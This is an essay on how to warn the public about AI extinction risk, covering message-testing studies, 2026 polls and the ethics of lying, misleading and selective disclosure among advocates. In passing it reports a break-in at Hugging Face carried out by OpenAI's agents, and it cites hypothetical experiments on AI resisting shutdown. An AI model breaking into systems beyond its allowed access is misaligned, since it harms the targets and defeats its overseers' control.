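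Seismic's ranking is evidence about which messages people think would motivate them. It does not measure belief, since someone can be sure that AI will destroy jobs and also see a serious chance of extinction, but feel able to do something only about jobs. It does not measure credibility either, because respondents judged messages that varied in theme and style, not in who delivered them. The ranking therefore cannot show whether a professor would have done better with the extinction messages than a blogger.

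People may also be wrong about what would motivate them. In Seismic's focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. To measure action, a researcher would have to show each person one message and then give them a real chance to act, such as by emailing their representative. If 10 per cent of people acted after one message and 12 per cent after another, the study would need about 3,800 readers per message to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

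If a message about jobs gets people to act, they will act on jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* expresses the hope that rules adopted in response to everyday harms, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, will also reduce catastrophic risks. It acknowledges that campaigns could stall at smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots. The ranking provides no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

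### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics worry that extinction warnings work too well and draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

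In Hoes and Gilardi's study, three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either the catastrophic risks, the present harms or the benefits of AI. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines differed in topic but as little as possible in style. Hou and colleagues had instead changed how articles described AI and kept the substance the same.

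The headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably make present harms seem less serious:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | +0.18 | 1–5 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | +0.12* | 1–5 |
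| Their likelihood | Second | +0.36* | 1–10 |
| Their likelihood | Third | +0.07* | 1–10 |
| Their impact if they happen | Second | −0.42* | 1–10 |
| Their impact if they happen | Third | +0.11* | 1–10 |

An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed significance and is the only sign of distraction, but it did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

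People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whatever they had read. The question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 could truthfully have called it unlikely. Participants in the third experiment also thought catastrophic risks would have about as much impact as present harms if they happened, which is harder to explain. Perhaps they rated the impact of a catastrophe lower because they did not expect one, even though they were asked to suppose it had occurred.

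These results make it hard to argue that reading about extinction stops ordinary people caring about bias or misinformation, at least straight after a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about governments and funders, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a legislature that spends a month on one has a month less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, makes a similar distinction and treats the effect on institutions' agendas and funding as an open question.

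### Arguments and news stories about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with other dangers, while AI Impacts tested different arguments for a single danger. In its four informal polls, about 570 people estimated the risk before and after reading one argument. Estimates tended to fall when the pollsters included counterarguments below the argument. In the main poll of 500 people, without counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen.

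The arguments that raised estimates most were that AI could give some people the power to impose a future others would consider catastrophic, that it could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, and that events could move too fast for humans to influence. Arguments about AI systems as rivals with goals of their own raised estimates less. Too few people read each argument for this order to mean much by itself, but later polls found a similar pattern. In September 2026, 52 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports more worry about misuse than about AI acting by itself. A speaker may therefore be easier to believe if she warns about misuse, but that is a different danger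 from AI acting by itself.

AI Impacts also asked how compelling people found each argument. The dummy argument about music production ranked third from the top on this measure but third from the bottom for raising estimates. A reader of the AI Impacts post on LessWrong suggested that people had found it a compelling argument about music. Such ratings may instead have little to do with belief. One participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. This is a reason for caution about Seismic's ranking, which also depends on which messages people judge compelling.

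The answers also depended on how people gave them. Estimates were substantially lower when participants chose from buttons with ranges, perhaps because two of the buttons were "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent". People changed their answers more often with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. These effects make an average rise of 1.3 points difficult to interpret.

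Real news coverage seems to have had a larger effect. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Everyone in a survey saw the same video or article about the dangers of AI, chosen from three videos and seven articles. Before and after seeing it, they listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

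The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. On average, 40 per cent of people moved AI up their list or added it, ranging from 26 to 64 per cent depending on the item. The second result is weaker than it looks because Georgiadis counted only moves upwards. If people reordered their lists at random the second time, some would have moved AI up, and the study would have counted this as greater awareness. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this problem, but the study, like the poll at Soares's Harvard event, had no control group.

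Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. But the videos featured Elon Musk, the YouTube star PewDiePie and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and all three Dutch-language items were articles, so the difference could be due to the speakers or the country as well as the medium. Readers of Otto's summary disagreed about why the most successful item, a CNN clip, worked. One credited its success to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another replied that an article mostly about Hawking had done nothing remarkable, and that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who spoke very well. A third suspected that longer items had larger effects. The ten items differed in speaker, length, medium and argument, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

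In these studies, average beliefs moved somewhat towards the warning after a few headlines, a short argument or a video, which contradicts the idea that people shut out any mention of extinction. However, all of the studies collected answers within minutes, and none of the results shows that anyone acted on AI risk.

### What Americans feared in the autumn of 2026

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also says that three years of prominent warnings had produced "no strong evidence for growing public concern" about existential risks, and suggests that much of the population may be unable to engage with them. Part of the evidence is Google search data up to September 2025. Few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, during heavy news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide linked to a chatbot.

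A year later that claim looks too strong. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. A general reluctance to think about death can't explain why only liberals became more concerned. The explanation may be political, since Trump calls the warnings a hoax, but these figures alone don't show that.

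Even Seismic's reasoning allows for such a change. The paper acknowledges that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion, and argues that it could do so because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. By that reasoning, a warning about losing control of AI should become more effective once people have heard of something like it happening, and many people had by September 2026.

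Whether the public has been "moved" depends on which of three things a poll measures. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a danger. Salience is how important they consider it compared with other problems, or whether they think of it unprompted. Willingness to act is what they would do about it even if it took money, time or effort. Someone can be very concerned about extinction but rank it below food prices and never write to a politician about it.

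Concern was widespread, but the level depended heavily on the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC News poll reported by The Pulse of NH, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The figures were 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computers, 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 per cent for greater inequality. Extinction had the lowest figure of the five dangers reported, which partly supports Seismic's ranking.

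AI also seems to have become more salient. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in a Chapman University survey in spring 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third among Americans' fears and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, both ahead of climate change. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, since one asked about AI as a single problem and the other about particular harms. The other AI fears that Marketplace mentions are about the environment, work and personal relationships. None is about extinction, so AI can become more salient without existential risk doing so.

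Some polls can't measure salience because respondents never have to choose. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. Respondents could give both the top rating. Seismic chose its method because it forces people to put one message ahead of another. Loss of control can therefore do as well as jobs in one survey, and existential risk much worse in another, without anyone changing their mind.

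There is the least evidence on willingness to act. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55 per cent thought slowing development would be good and 13 per cent bad. But people can support a policy in a survey without doing anything about it. The most visible public resistance has been to data centres. About two-thirds of Americans oppose them, and opposition is higher when the site is in their own community. This fits Seismic's view that people respond to what is concrete and near, though many opponents may object to the noise without having an opinion on whether AI could cause extinction.

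### Why the polls cannot identify a cause

News reports often attribute these figures to the warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presents the mid-September *Politico* poll as a sign that Americans believe what AI leaders tell them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is more careful and says only that the result followed warnings from industry figures.

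Such a national poll can't separate the effects of the Hugging Face break-in, the people who gave warnings and the dangers they warned about, because all of these reached the public within about two months and depended on one another. The break-in made the warnings more plausible, the warnings gave people a reason to care about the break-in, and much of the public learned of it from OpenAI, whose agents were responsible.

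Chapman University collected its data before the summer, so neither the break-in nor Coxon can have put AI among the top ten fears. Saad reports that worry about losing one's job to technology also rose by seven points in a year, and warnings about extinction are unlikely to have caused that. Some of the increase in fear of extinction may be part of a broader turn against AI. But the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36 to 39 per cent between August and 20 September, according to The Straits Times, and a change that small could be due to chance.

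In the same poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Comparing their fears with the other respondents' wouldn't show how the news affected people's fears, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it.

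## Adapting a message without misleading people about the risk

A campaigner who fears that humans will lose control of AI can truthfully tell a union meeting that AI threatens members' jobs. She has changed the subject of her warning rather than its wording. Whether she has deceived the members depends on what they conclude from her not mentioning loss of control.

### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

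Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. On the standard definition, given in *Lying and Deception*, you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. Several philosophers now argue that a lie doesn't require this intent, since a thief can lie about a theft that everyone in the room watched, without hoping to fool anyone. Because the standard definition depends on what the speaker believes, a researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI, and says 50 per cent to alarm people, is lying under it even if 50 per cent later turns out to be the better estimate.

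You can mislead someone with a true statement. In *Scientific deceit*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John (2018) describes misleading as saying something you believe to be true while intending your hearer to infer something false. In his example, an old man asks how his son is. The speaker knows that the son died that morning, but replies, "I saw him yesterday and he seemed fine."

Some philosophers think misleading is less bad than lying, because the hearer is partly responsible for drawing the false conclusion. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that deliberately misleading someone is morally no better than lying to them, except in special contexts such as courtrooms. John thinks the difference matters even less when scientists address the public, because most listeners lack the training to notice what a careful phrase leaves open. Most people who hear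 a warning about how AI systems acquire their goals also lack that training.

People can also deceive by staying silent. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, Ellin counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. For John, this depends on what the audience expects. A senior epidemiologist deceives people if she stays out of a debate about a vaccine knowing that they will take her silence to mean it is safe, but an unknown scientist who never publishes a dull result deceives nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), it is still disputed whether you deceive people if you keep them from learning something true but give them no false belief.

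A speaker can manipulate people without giving them false beliefs. On an influential account by the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996), a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator himself considers appropriate. On this account, a speaker who thinks AI deserves moderate concern but shows frightening footage to cause panic is manipulating his audience, even if the footage is genuine. A speaker who shows it because he sincerely thinks panic is the right response is not manipulating them. Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, and they might object to both speakers.

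Legitimate selection is choosing which true things to say without doing any of this.

### The argument for adapting a message

The case for telling different audiences different things has three premises:

1. Every message selects from what the speaker knows.
2. Audiences differ in what they know and care about, so no single selection suits them all.
3. A selection is honest if every statement in it is true and the speaker believes it.
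4. So a speaker can honestly give different audiences different selections.

Medvecky (2017) points out in *Fairness in Knowing* that science communicators decide which knowledge to share and who gets access to it, whether or not they acknowledge it. The LessWrong essay *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* notes that even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good.

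The communication researcher Matthew Nisbet is the best-known defender of the second premise. In a 2007 article in *Science*, he and the journalist Chris Mooney argued that technical detail alone leaves most of the public unmoved, and that scientists should present their findings in terms their audience already cares about. For example, they could present climate change to evangelical Christians as a question of religious morality. Nisbet also held that the framing must stay true to the science.

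The third premise is false, as another of John's examples shows. On three successive days, an epidemiologist makes a true statement about a vaccine on the radio: one study found no side effects, a second study found none, and nobody knows of a plausible way the vaccine could cause them. She doesn't mention that it had side effects in animals. Listeners who put her statements together will reasonably conclude that the vaccine's safety has been established, though no competent colleague who considered the animal result would say so.

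Probability theory shows how much difference such a selection can make. Suppose researchers have run ten separate experiments on whether AI systems resist being switched off. Each had a 60 per cent chance of finding resistance if AI is dangerous and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of danger hears about three experiments that found resistance. What she should conclude depends on how the speaker chose them (the figures are invented):

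| What the listener knows | Her new probability |
|---|---|
| The speaker picked three experiments at random, and all found resistance | 27% |
| The speaker looked through all ten for three that found resistance | 12% |
| Only these three of the ten found resistance | 2% |

If a speaker presents three of ten results and lets a listener think he picked them at random, when the other seven showed nothing, he raises her estimate from 10 to 27 per cent. All ten results together should have lowered it to 2 per cent.

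A better third premise would also address the beliefs a message leaves people with. Requiring only that the speaker not intend to create false beliefs would excuse people who avoid thinking about how others will understand them. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe take a much stricter view. They call it lying to hide your beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things, whatever your intentions. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the pair, accepts that people can lie by accident under this definition. But any short talk about AI will predictably leave somebody with a wrong idea, so a rule this strict would condemn almost everyone who speaks in public.

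A workable rule falls between the two. A speaker should tell the truth and prevent false beliefs that she can foresee, that bear on what she is asking of her audience, and that she could prevent in a sentence or two. These include false beliefs about how sure she is. Under this rule, the conclusion still holds for most adaptations, such as dropping jargon or choosing local examples.

### When scientists are tempted to say less than they know

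In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that as a scientist he felt bound to include all the doubts and caveats, but as someone who wanted to reduce a danger he needed media coverage, which rewards simple and frightening statements. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest. Critics often quoted this as permission to exaggerate and left out his next sentence, in which he said he hoped that meant being both. He later recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, with longer articles and books for anyone who wanted the caveats. He influenced other climate scientists who spoke out, including Michael Mann, who acknowledges this in *If You See Something, Say Something* (2014).

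John rejects the assumption that scientists owe the public honesty in the ordinary sense. Sincerity, openness and transparency are not basic duties of scientists either, argues John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, a paper about climate science. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, summarises his reasons:

- **Sincerity.** A spokesperson for a scientific panel may properly report a consensus she privately doubts. She should not announce as science something she believes on evidence that nobody has reviewed.
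- **Transparency.** Many people have a false picture of how science works. They may lose trust in a sound result when they see how researchers reached it, for example if they don't realise that it can help science when some researchers cling stubbornly to a new theory.
- **Honesty about uncertainty.** Officials and voters may take an admission of doubt as a reason to do nothing. An estimate that sounds more precise than it is might "well-lead" them, meaning that it leads them to a true belief.

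John proposes replacing these duties with a ban on "wishful speaking". A scientist speaks wishfully when she makes a claim that the evidence doesn't establish by her field's standards, and makes it because people believing it would do good, whether or not it is true. This ban is in tension with his point about uncertainty, since a scientist who gives a falsely precise figure to influence her audience seems to be speaking wishfully. John could answer that the ban applies to the broader claim people take from the figure, such as that warming will be severe, and that the evidence does establish this claim.

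Critics accuse John of paternalism. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90 per cent of doctors said they would not tell patients they had cancer, partly because they feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore takes the survey as a reminder that experts often don't trust the public, which he considers at least as important as the public's distrust of experts. Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*. Figdor objects that the public doesn't simply defer to science, but chooses whether to believe scientific bodies or their many competitors. If so, a scientific body that slants its figures gives people a reason to believe someone else.

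*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news increases trust in science but openness about bad news reduces it, so lying is currently the best way to increase trust. The paper treats this as a problem and proposes teaching people that science is fallible. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust erodes once people suspect someone is withholding information for their own good. Both could be right, since concealing bad news can protect trust until people suspect it.

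John's argument against sincerity is hard to apply to AI risk because it depends on an institution with agreed standards for deciding when the evidence establishes a claim, as climate science has. No field has an agreed method for turning evidence into a probability of losing control of AI, and when AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or a similar disaster, the mean answer was more than three times the median. A researcher who says "I put it at 10 per cent" is reporting her own belief. If she doesn't believe it, the statement is false, and listeners have no institutional procedure to give them another reason to take it seriously.

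### Two tests and their limits

A speaker can check an adapted message by asking whether her audience would feel deceived if they learned how she had chosen it. Nobody would feel deceived to learn that a scientist had replaced "mesa-optimizer" with plain English, but the patients of 1961 would have had good reason to feel deceived. Nirit Weiss-Blatt reacted this way to effective altruists' old advice to keep quiet about AI in public, which she treated as proof of bad faith.

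Listeners' feelings are an imperfect guide, however. Opponents may claim to feel deceived by any choice a speaker makes, while supporters may forgive an exaggeration because they like the cause. People who think scientists always report everything could feel cheated by normal editing. It is better for the speaker to imagine listeners who are undecided and know that all messages are selective. It is better still to explain her choices to a few real outsiders and ask what they think, because she is likely to imagine listeners who agree with her.

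She can also ask whether she would give every audience the same probability for the same event by the same date. An adviser who says 5 per cent to a senator and 25 per cent to her friends fails this test, as does a campaigner who does the reverse. *On lies and liars* describes how people can do this without feeling dishonest, by stressing different parts of their beliefs to different people until each listener thinks he alone has heard their real opinion. It recommends making important claims in public, where audiences can compare them.

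A liar can pass this test by telling everyone the same lie, and someone who never gives a probability passes it automatically. The test also doesn't cover emphasis. A speaker may also have two honest numbers. For example, her own analysis might give 25 per cent, but she might settle on 15 after averaging it with the 5 per cent given by equally careful colleagues. She can report either 25 or 15, provided she says which it is and doesn't keep the higher figure for friends and the lower one for officials.

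### A campaigner who speaks only of jobs

Suppose the campaigner at the union meeting thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. She talks only about jobs because she is following the advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to discuss everyday harms.

When someone talks about one danger, people don't normally infer that the speaker sees no others. A dentist who lectures on sugar doesn't imply that smoking is safe. If the campaigner asks the union to support retraining for displaced workers, and she really wants it, she hasn't misled members about anything they agreed to, though they may be surprised to learn later of her greater fear.

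It would be different if she asked them to support a cap on the computing power AI companies may use, and presented it as a way to protect jobs. If she thinks the cap would help prevent loss of control but do little for employment, she is getting their support with a reason she doesn't believe, and they could rightly feel used. She should also answer direct questions truthfully. If the chair asks what worries her most about AI, answering "unemployment" would be a lie. If someone asks about extinction, she should give the same 10 per cent that she would give a colleague.

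A speaker doesn't have to share every fact that might change what an audience thinks of her. *On lies and liars* accepts that people may even lie to protect their private lives. But her views on the dangers of AI are not private in this sense when she has come to talk about those dangers. She could say that she also fears something worse and is happy to discuss it afterwards. Some members may then trust her less about jobs, but they will be able to judge for themselves.

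The strategy may also fail to win support. In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an organiser describes about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. The organiser had expected people who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral argument. But PauseAI got no response when it shared its material with a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to AI-generated art, and campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does, even when the immediate subject is something else. At a protest about Google DeepMind breaking safety commitments, for instance, the signs and speeches gave extinction as a major reason to care. This is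 one person's account of one group, and the artists might have ignored a message about extinction too.

### A researcher who leaves out the worst outcomes

Another researcher writes an introduction to alignment for machine-learning specialists. She explains how systems can exploit badly chosen objectives, but doesn't mention that she thinks the problem could end in human extinction. She hopes that readers who accept the early steps will be more open to that conclusion later.

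Members of the rationalist community argued about this approach after Gates and Burns found that machine-learning researchers preferred the less alarming material. One suggested that a writer could start with points that fit a reader's existing views and let the reader work out the implications. A few months later, the reader might be more receptive to arguments about existential risk, or might even come up with them independently. He compared this to a propaganda technique. Another member was alarmed and objected that the method was "symmetric", meaning it would work equally well for a false conclusion, and that people who care about truth should discard any argument whose strength doesn't depend on its being true.

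Suppose, to illustrate the objection, that a technique wins over 60 per cent of listeners whether the claim is true or false. An argument that listeners can check wins over 60 per cent if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. If speakers promote true and false claims equally often, half of the people won over by the technique will believe something false, compared with a quarter of those won over by the argument.

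But no speaker can entirely avoid symmetric methods, since short sentences, a friendly tone and good timing help false claims as well as true ones. The objection to these methods is strongest when they replace evidence, as when jargon makes an empty explanation more satisfying. It is much weaker when they get people to look at evidence they can then assess.

The member who had proposed the approach withdrew the comparison with propaganda but defended the rest. He had not suggested saying anything untrue, and he would be happy for people who think AI is safe to introduce their arguments to him in the same way. He expected the most truthful arguments to win if everyone did this. He also thought it more ethical to influence which topics people consider than to push them towards a conclusion, because people who considered the topic might discover that he was wrong.

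He is willing to be treated the same way, which is a version of the first test and counts in his favour. His expectation that truth would win is weaker, because it depends on people hearing both sides, and someone who reads one introduction may never read another.

Whether the researcher's introduction misleads anyone depends largely on when she tells readers about the worst possible outcomes. A physics course can leave nuclear weapons until its last week without deceiving its students. Readers have little reason to complain if they learn about these outcomes before they have to decide anything, such as whether to change fields or sign an open letter. They have more reason to feel deceived if she recruits them first and tells them afterwards. She can remove most of the doubt by saying at the start that some researchers, herself included, think failures could be catastrophic, and that she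 will explain their reasons later. This lets her keep the order she wanted, although a few readers may stop reading there.

### An adviser who softens a probability

A policy adviser thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A senator asks for her own estimate, and she worries that the true answer will make her sound like a fanatic. She could reply in several ways:

| What she says | What she has done |
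|---|---|
| "I'd put it at about 5 per cent." | Lied |
| "The typical AI researcher says 5 per cent." | Misled him, since he will think she agrees |
| "Even if the chance is tiny, the consequences would be enormous." | Misled him, since he will think she considers it tiny |
| "The typical researcher says 5 per cent. I say 25, and I can explain why." | Adapted her answer honestly |

The third reply closely resembles one that Soares, in the discussion of his essay, criticises when it comes from people who believe the danger is substantial. A participant adds that it also puts listeners off, because they are often told to worry about improbable dangers with huge consequences and have learned to ignore such appeals.

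Softening a risk estimate to stay persuasive can backfire. Suppose a senator would support compulsory safety tests if he thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent. His adviser thinks it is at least that high, but she says 5 per cent to keep her influence with him, and he votes against the tests. If she had given her real estimate and he had believed it, he would have voted for them. She might reply that he wouldn't have believed it, and that a reputation for moderation will help her next time. But that reputation rests on a view she doesn't hold, and when the next bill arrives she will have to give up the reputation or keep understating the risk.

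Jacob Coxon accused AI executives of something similar when he said many of them sound calmer in the press than in private. If they give different estimates of the same event in public and in private, they fail the second test. If they only choose milder words for the same estimate, they may still mislead listeners into thinking the estimate is lower.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends in the same discussion that people state their concerns plainly while making clear which parts their listener may not find obvious. He tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take what belongs to humans. He adapts how he presents a claim to what the listener already believes, without hiding how confident he is in it.

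### The argument among advocates about candour

Leahy and Gabe's essay criticizes people who reason roughly as the adviser does. These people would love progress towards human-level AI to stop, but they consider a halt infeasible and argue for something more modest. They keep quiet about wanting a halt so that politicians will take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its AI systems become more capable. They claimed that many AI safety researchers praised such policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would halt this progress altogether.

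When many researchers keep quiet about their views, they can give officials a false picture of expert opinion. Suppose 60 out of 100 safety researchers would prefer a halt, but only six of them say so publicly. An official who counts public statements will conclude that the idea is fringe. Leahy and Gabe say this happened to them. People they talked to told them they were a minority, and Dario Amodei could describe a moratorium as the extreme version of an extreme position. Leahy and Gabe think people should speak honestly even if they expect it to increase the danger, though they also think honesty will work better in the long run.

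The most common objection was to the word "lying". One commenter said that people ordinarily call this misleading, or a lie by omission, and that redefining "lying" made the other side look guilty before anyone had argued the point. The commenter also said it isn't dishonest to argue for a second-best policy. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere.

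Both objections are sound, but they leave the complaint about the false picture unanswered. An advocate of $15 who lets people believe that nobody serious wants $20 is misleading them. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Gabe agrees that people who hide their views make it harder for others to be honest. Since moving to Washington, though, she has become more sympathetic to those who work with government, and she thinks "lying" and "cowardice" are the wrong words.

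Nate Soares made a gentler and more practical case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks people who fear extinction should say so as if the belief were sensible, because listeners notice embarrassment and take it as a sign that the idea is shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years, was a much bigger worry.

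Soares also blames timid wording for the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction. He thinks politicians who heard little about extinction saw the bill as an attempt to control a normal young industry. He also thinks a mild remedy for a supposedly mortal danger looks suspicious. One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares admits that the veto is consistent with both views.

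His other evidence comes from requests for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time to read it. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and famous strangers rarely replied. Even if the seven were a random sample of their profession, the true rate of strong praise could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 96 per cent. The endorsements show that some influential people outside the field will publicly support a blunt message, but not that a milder book would have done worse. The dinner guest, meanwhile, held the blunt view before anyone expressed it.

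A critic thought a stronger version of SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. The critic attributed Washington's growing interest in AI risk almost entirely to AI systems becoming more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receiving him well since the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers had helped to change opinion. He recalled saying at the time that his version of the bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. If his memory is right, he was recommending a trade-off that someone who cared most about passing the bill could reasonably have refused.

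Being candid also means disclosing doubts about the remedy. Soares thinks people who are unsure whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent should set that dispute aside and say that the race to build superintelligence is reckless and should stop. A participant in the discussion who reasons from the lower figure replied that they couldn't honestly say this without specifying what kind of halt they meant, because a badly designed one could make things worse. They pointed out that Iranian leftists had confidently said the Shah's regime should end, when many different things could have replaced it. Someone else observed that people with such doubts often tell outsiders only that stopping is naive, without adding that they would stop if they knew how to do it well. One participant admitted making this mistake and resolved to say more consistently that they wish nobody were building such systems.

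## What speakers owe audiences about themselves

An accurate warning about AI can still mislead people about who is giving it. Listeners who can't check a technical argument have to rely on what they know about the speaker, so a false impression of her can distort their beliefs as much as a false statistic.

Arguably, speakers should disclose anything that would reasonably change how much weight an audience gives their word. This includes payment from a campaign group, because a paid speaker might give the warning whether or not the danger was real, which makes the warning weaker evidence. It also includes sharing a funder with the researchers she quotes, because listeners might otherwise treat her and the researchers as independent sources.

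The principle covers missing credentials too. A self-educated researcher doesn't have to begin every talk by saying he has no degree. But if the host introduces him as a professor, he should correct the mistake, since the audience would otherwise credit him with training and scrutiny he never had.

### Objections to the principle

Some listeners will react to a disclosure out of prejudice. After the 2026 campaign against effective altruism (EA), a conservative voter might stop listening as soon as a speaker mentions the movement. The word "reasonably" is meant to exclude such reactions, but the speaker decides which reactions are reasonable, and she has an interest in the answer. She can often avoid the problem by giving the relevant fact without the label. "The foundation that pays me also funds most of the people I've quoted" is more informative than "I'm an effective altruist".

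Being associated with the movement can hurt speakers professionally. One full-time organiser says the affiliation was part of the reason an employer turned them down, and that some people, especially in policy, refuse to speak at events that carry the movement's name.

A second worry is privacy. Audiences normally don't need to know about a speaker's religion, health or love life, but a marriage can be harder to classify. If a speaker's husband runs a fund that supports her field, she can mention his job without discussing their relationship. Demanding too much disclosure can also deter people from taking leadership posts. An experienced recruiter in the movement reports that several candidates declined such posts because they didn't want strangers criticising their personal lives on its forum.

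Membership of a loose network is also hard to define, and announcing it can mislead. A development economist who belongs to EA tells other economists so, because they correctly infer an interest in cost-effectiveness. The economist doesn't mention it to strangers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who would wrongly infer a strong concern about AI risk. Disclosing a specific fact, such as a grant from an EA foundation, is safer than using a label because the fact is clearly true or false.

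Disclosure could go on forever, since everyone has former employers, friends and old opinions. A listener who hears fifteen connections can't tell which ones matter. In a short talk, a speaker probably only needs to say who paid for the message and whether she gains if the audience does what she asks. She can put the rest on a web page.

### What disclosure does to trust

Speakers often fear that disclosure will make people dismiss a true warning. The best-known experiments on disclosure come from medicine, financial advice and the courtroom, so they apply to AI only by inference.

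*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, some rigorous and some poor. Each summary listed a drug company as the funder, listed the National Institutes of Health, or listed no funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with government funding. Doctors had some reason to be suspicious of company funding, but they marked down the rigorous company trials about as much as the poor ones.

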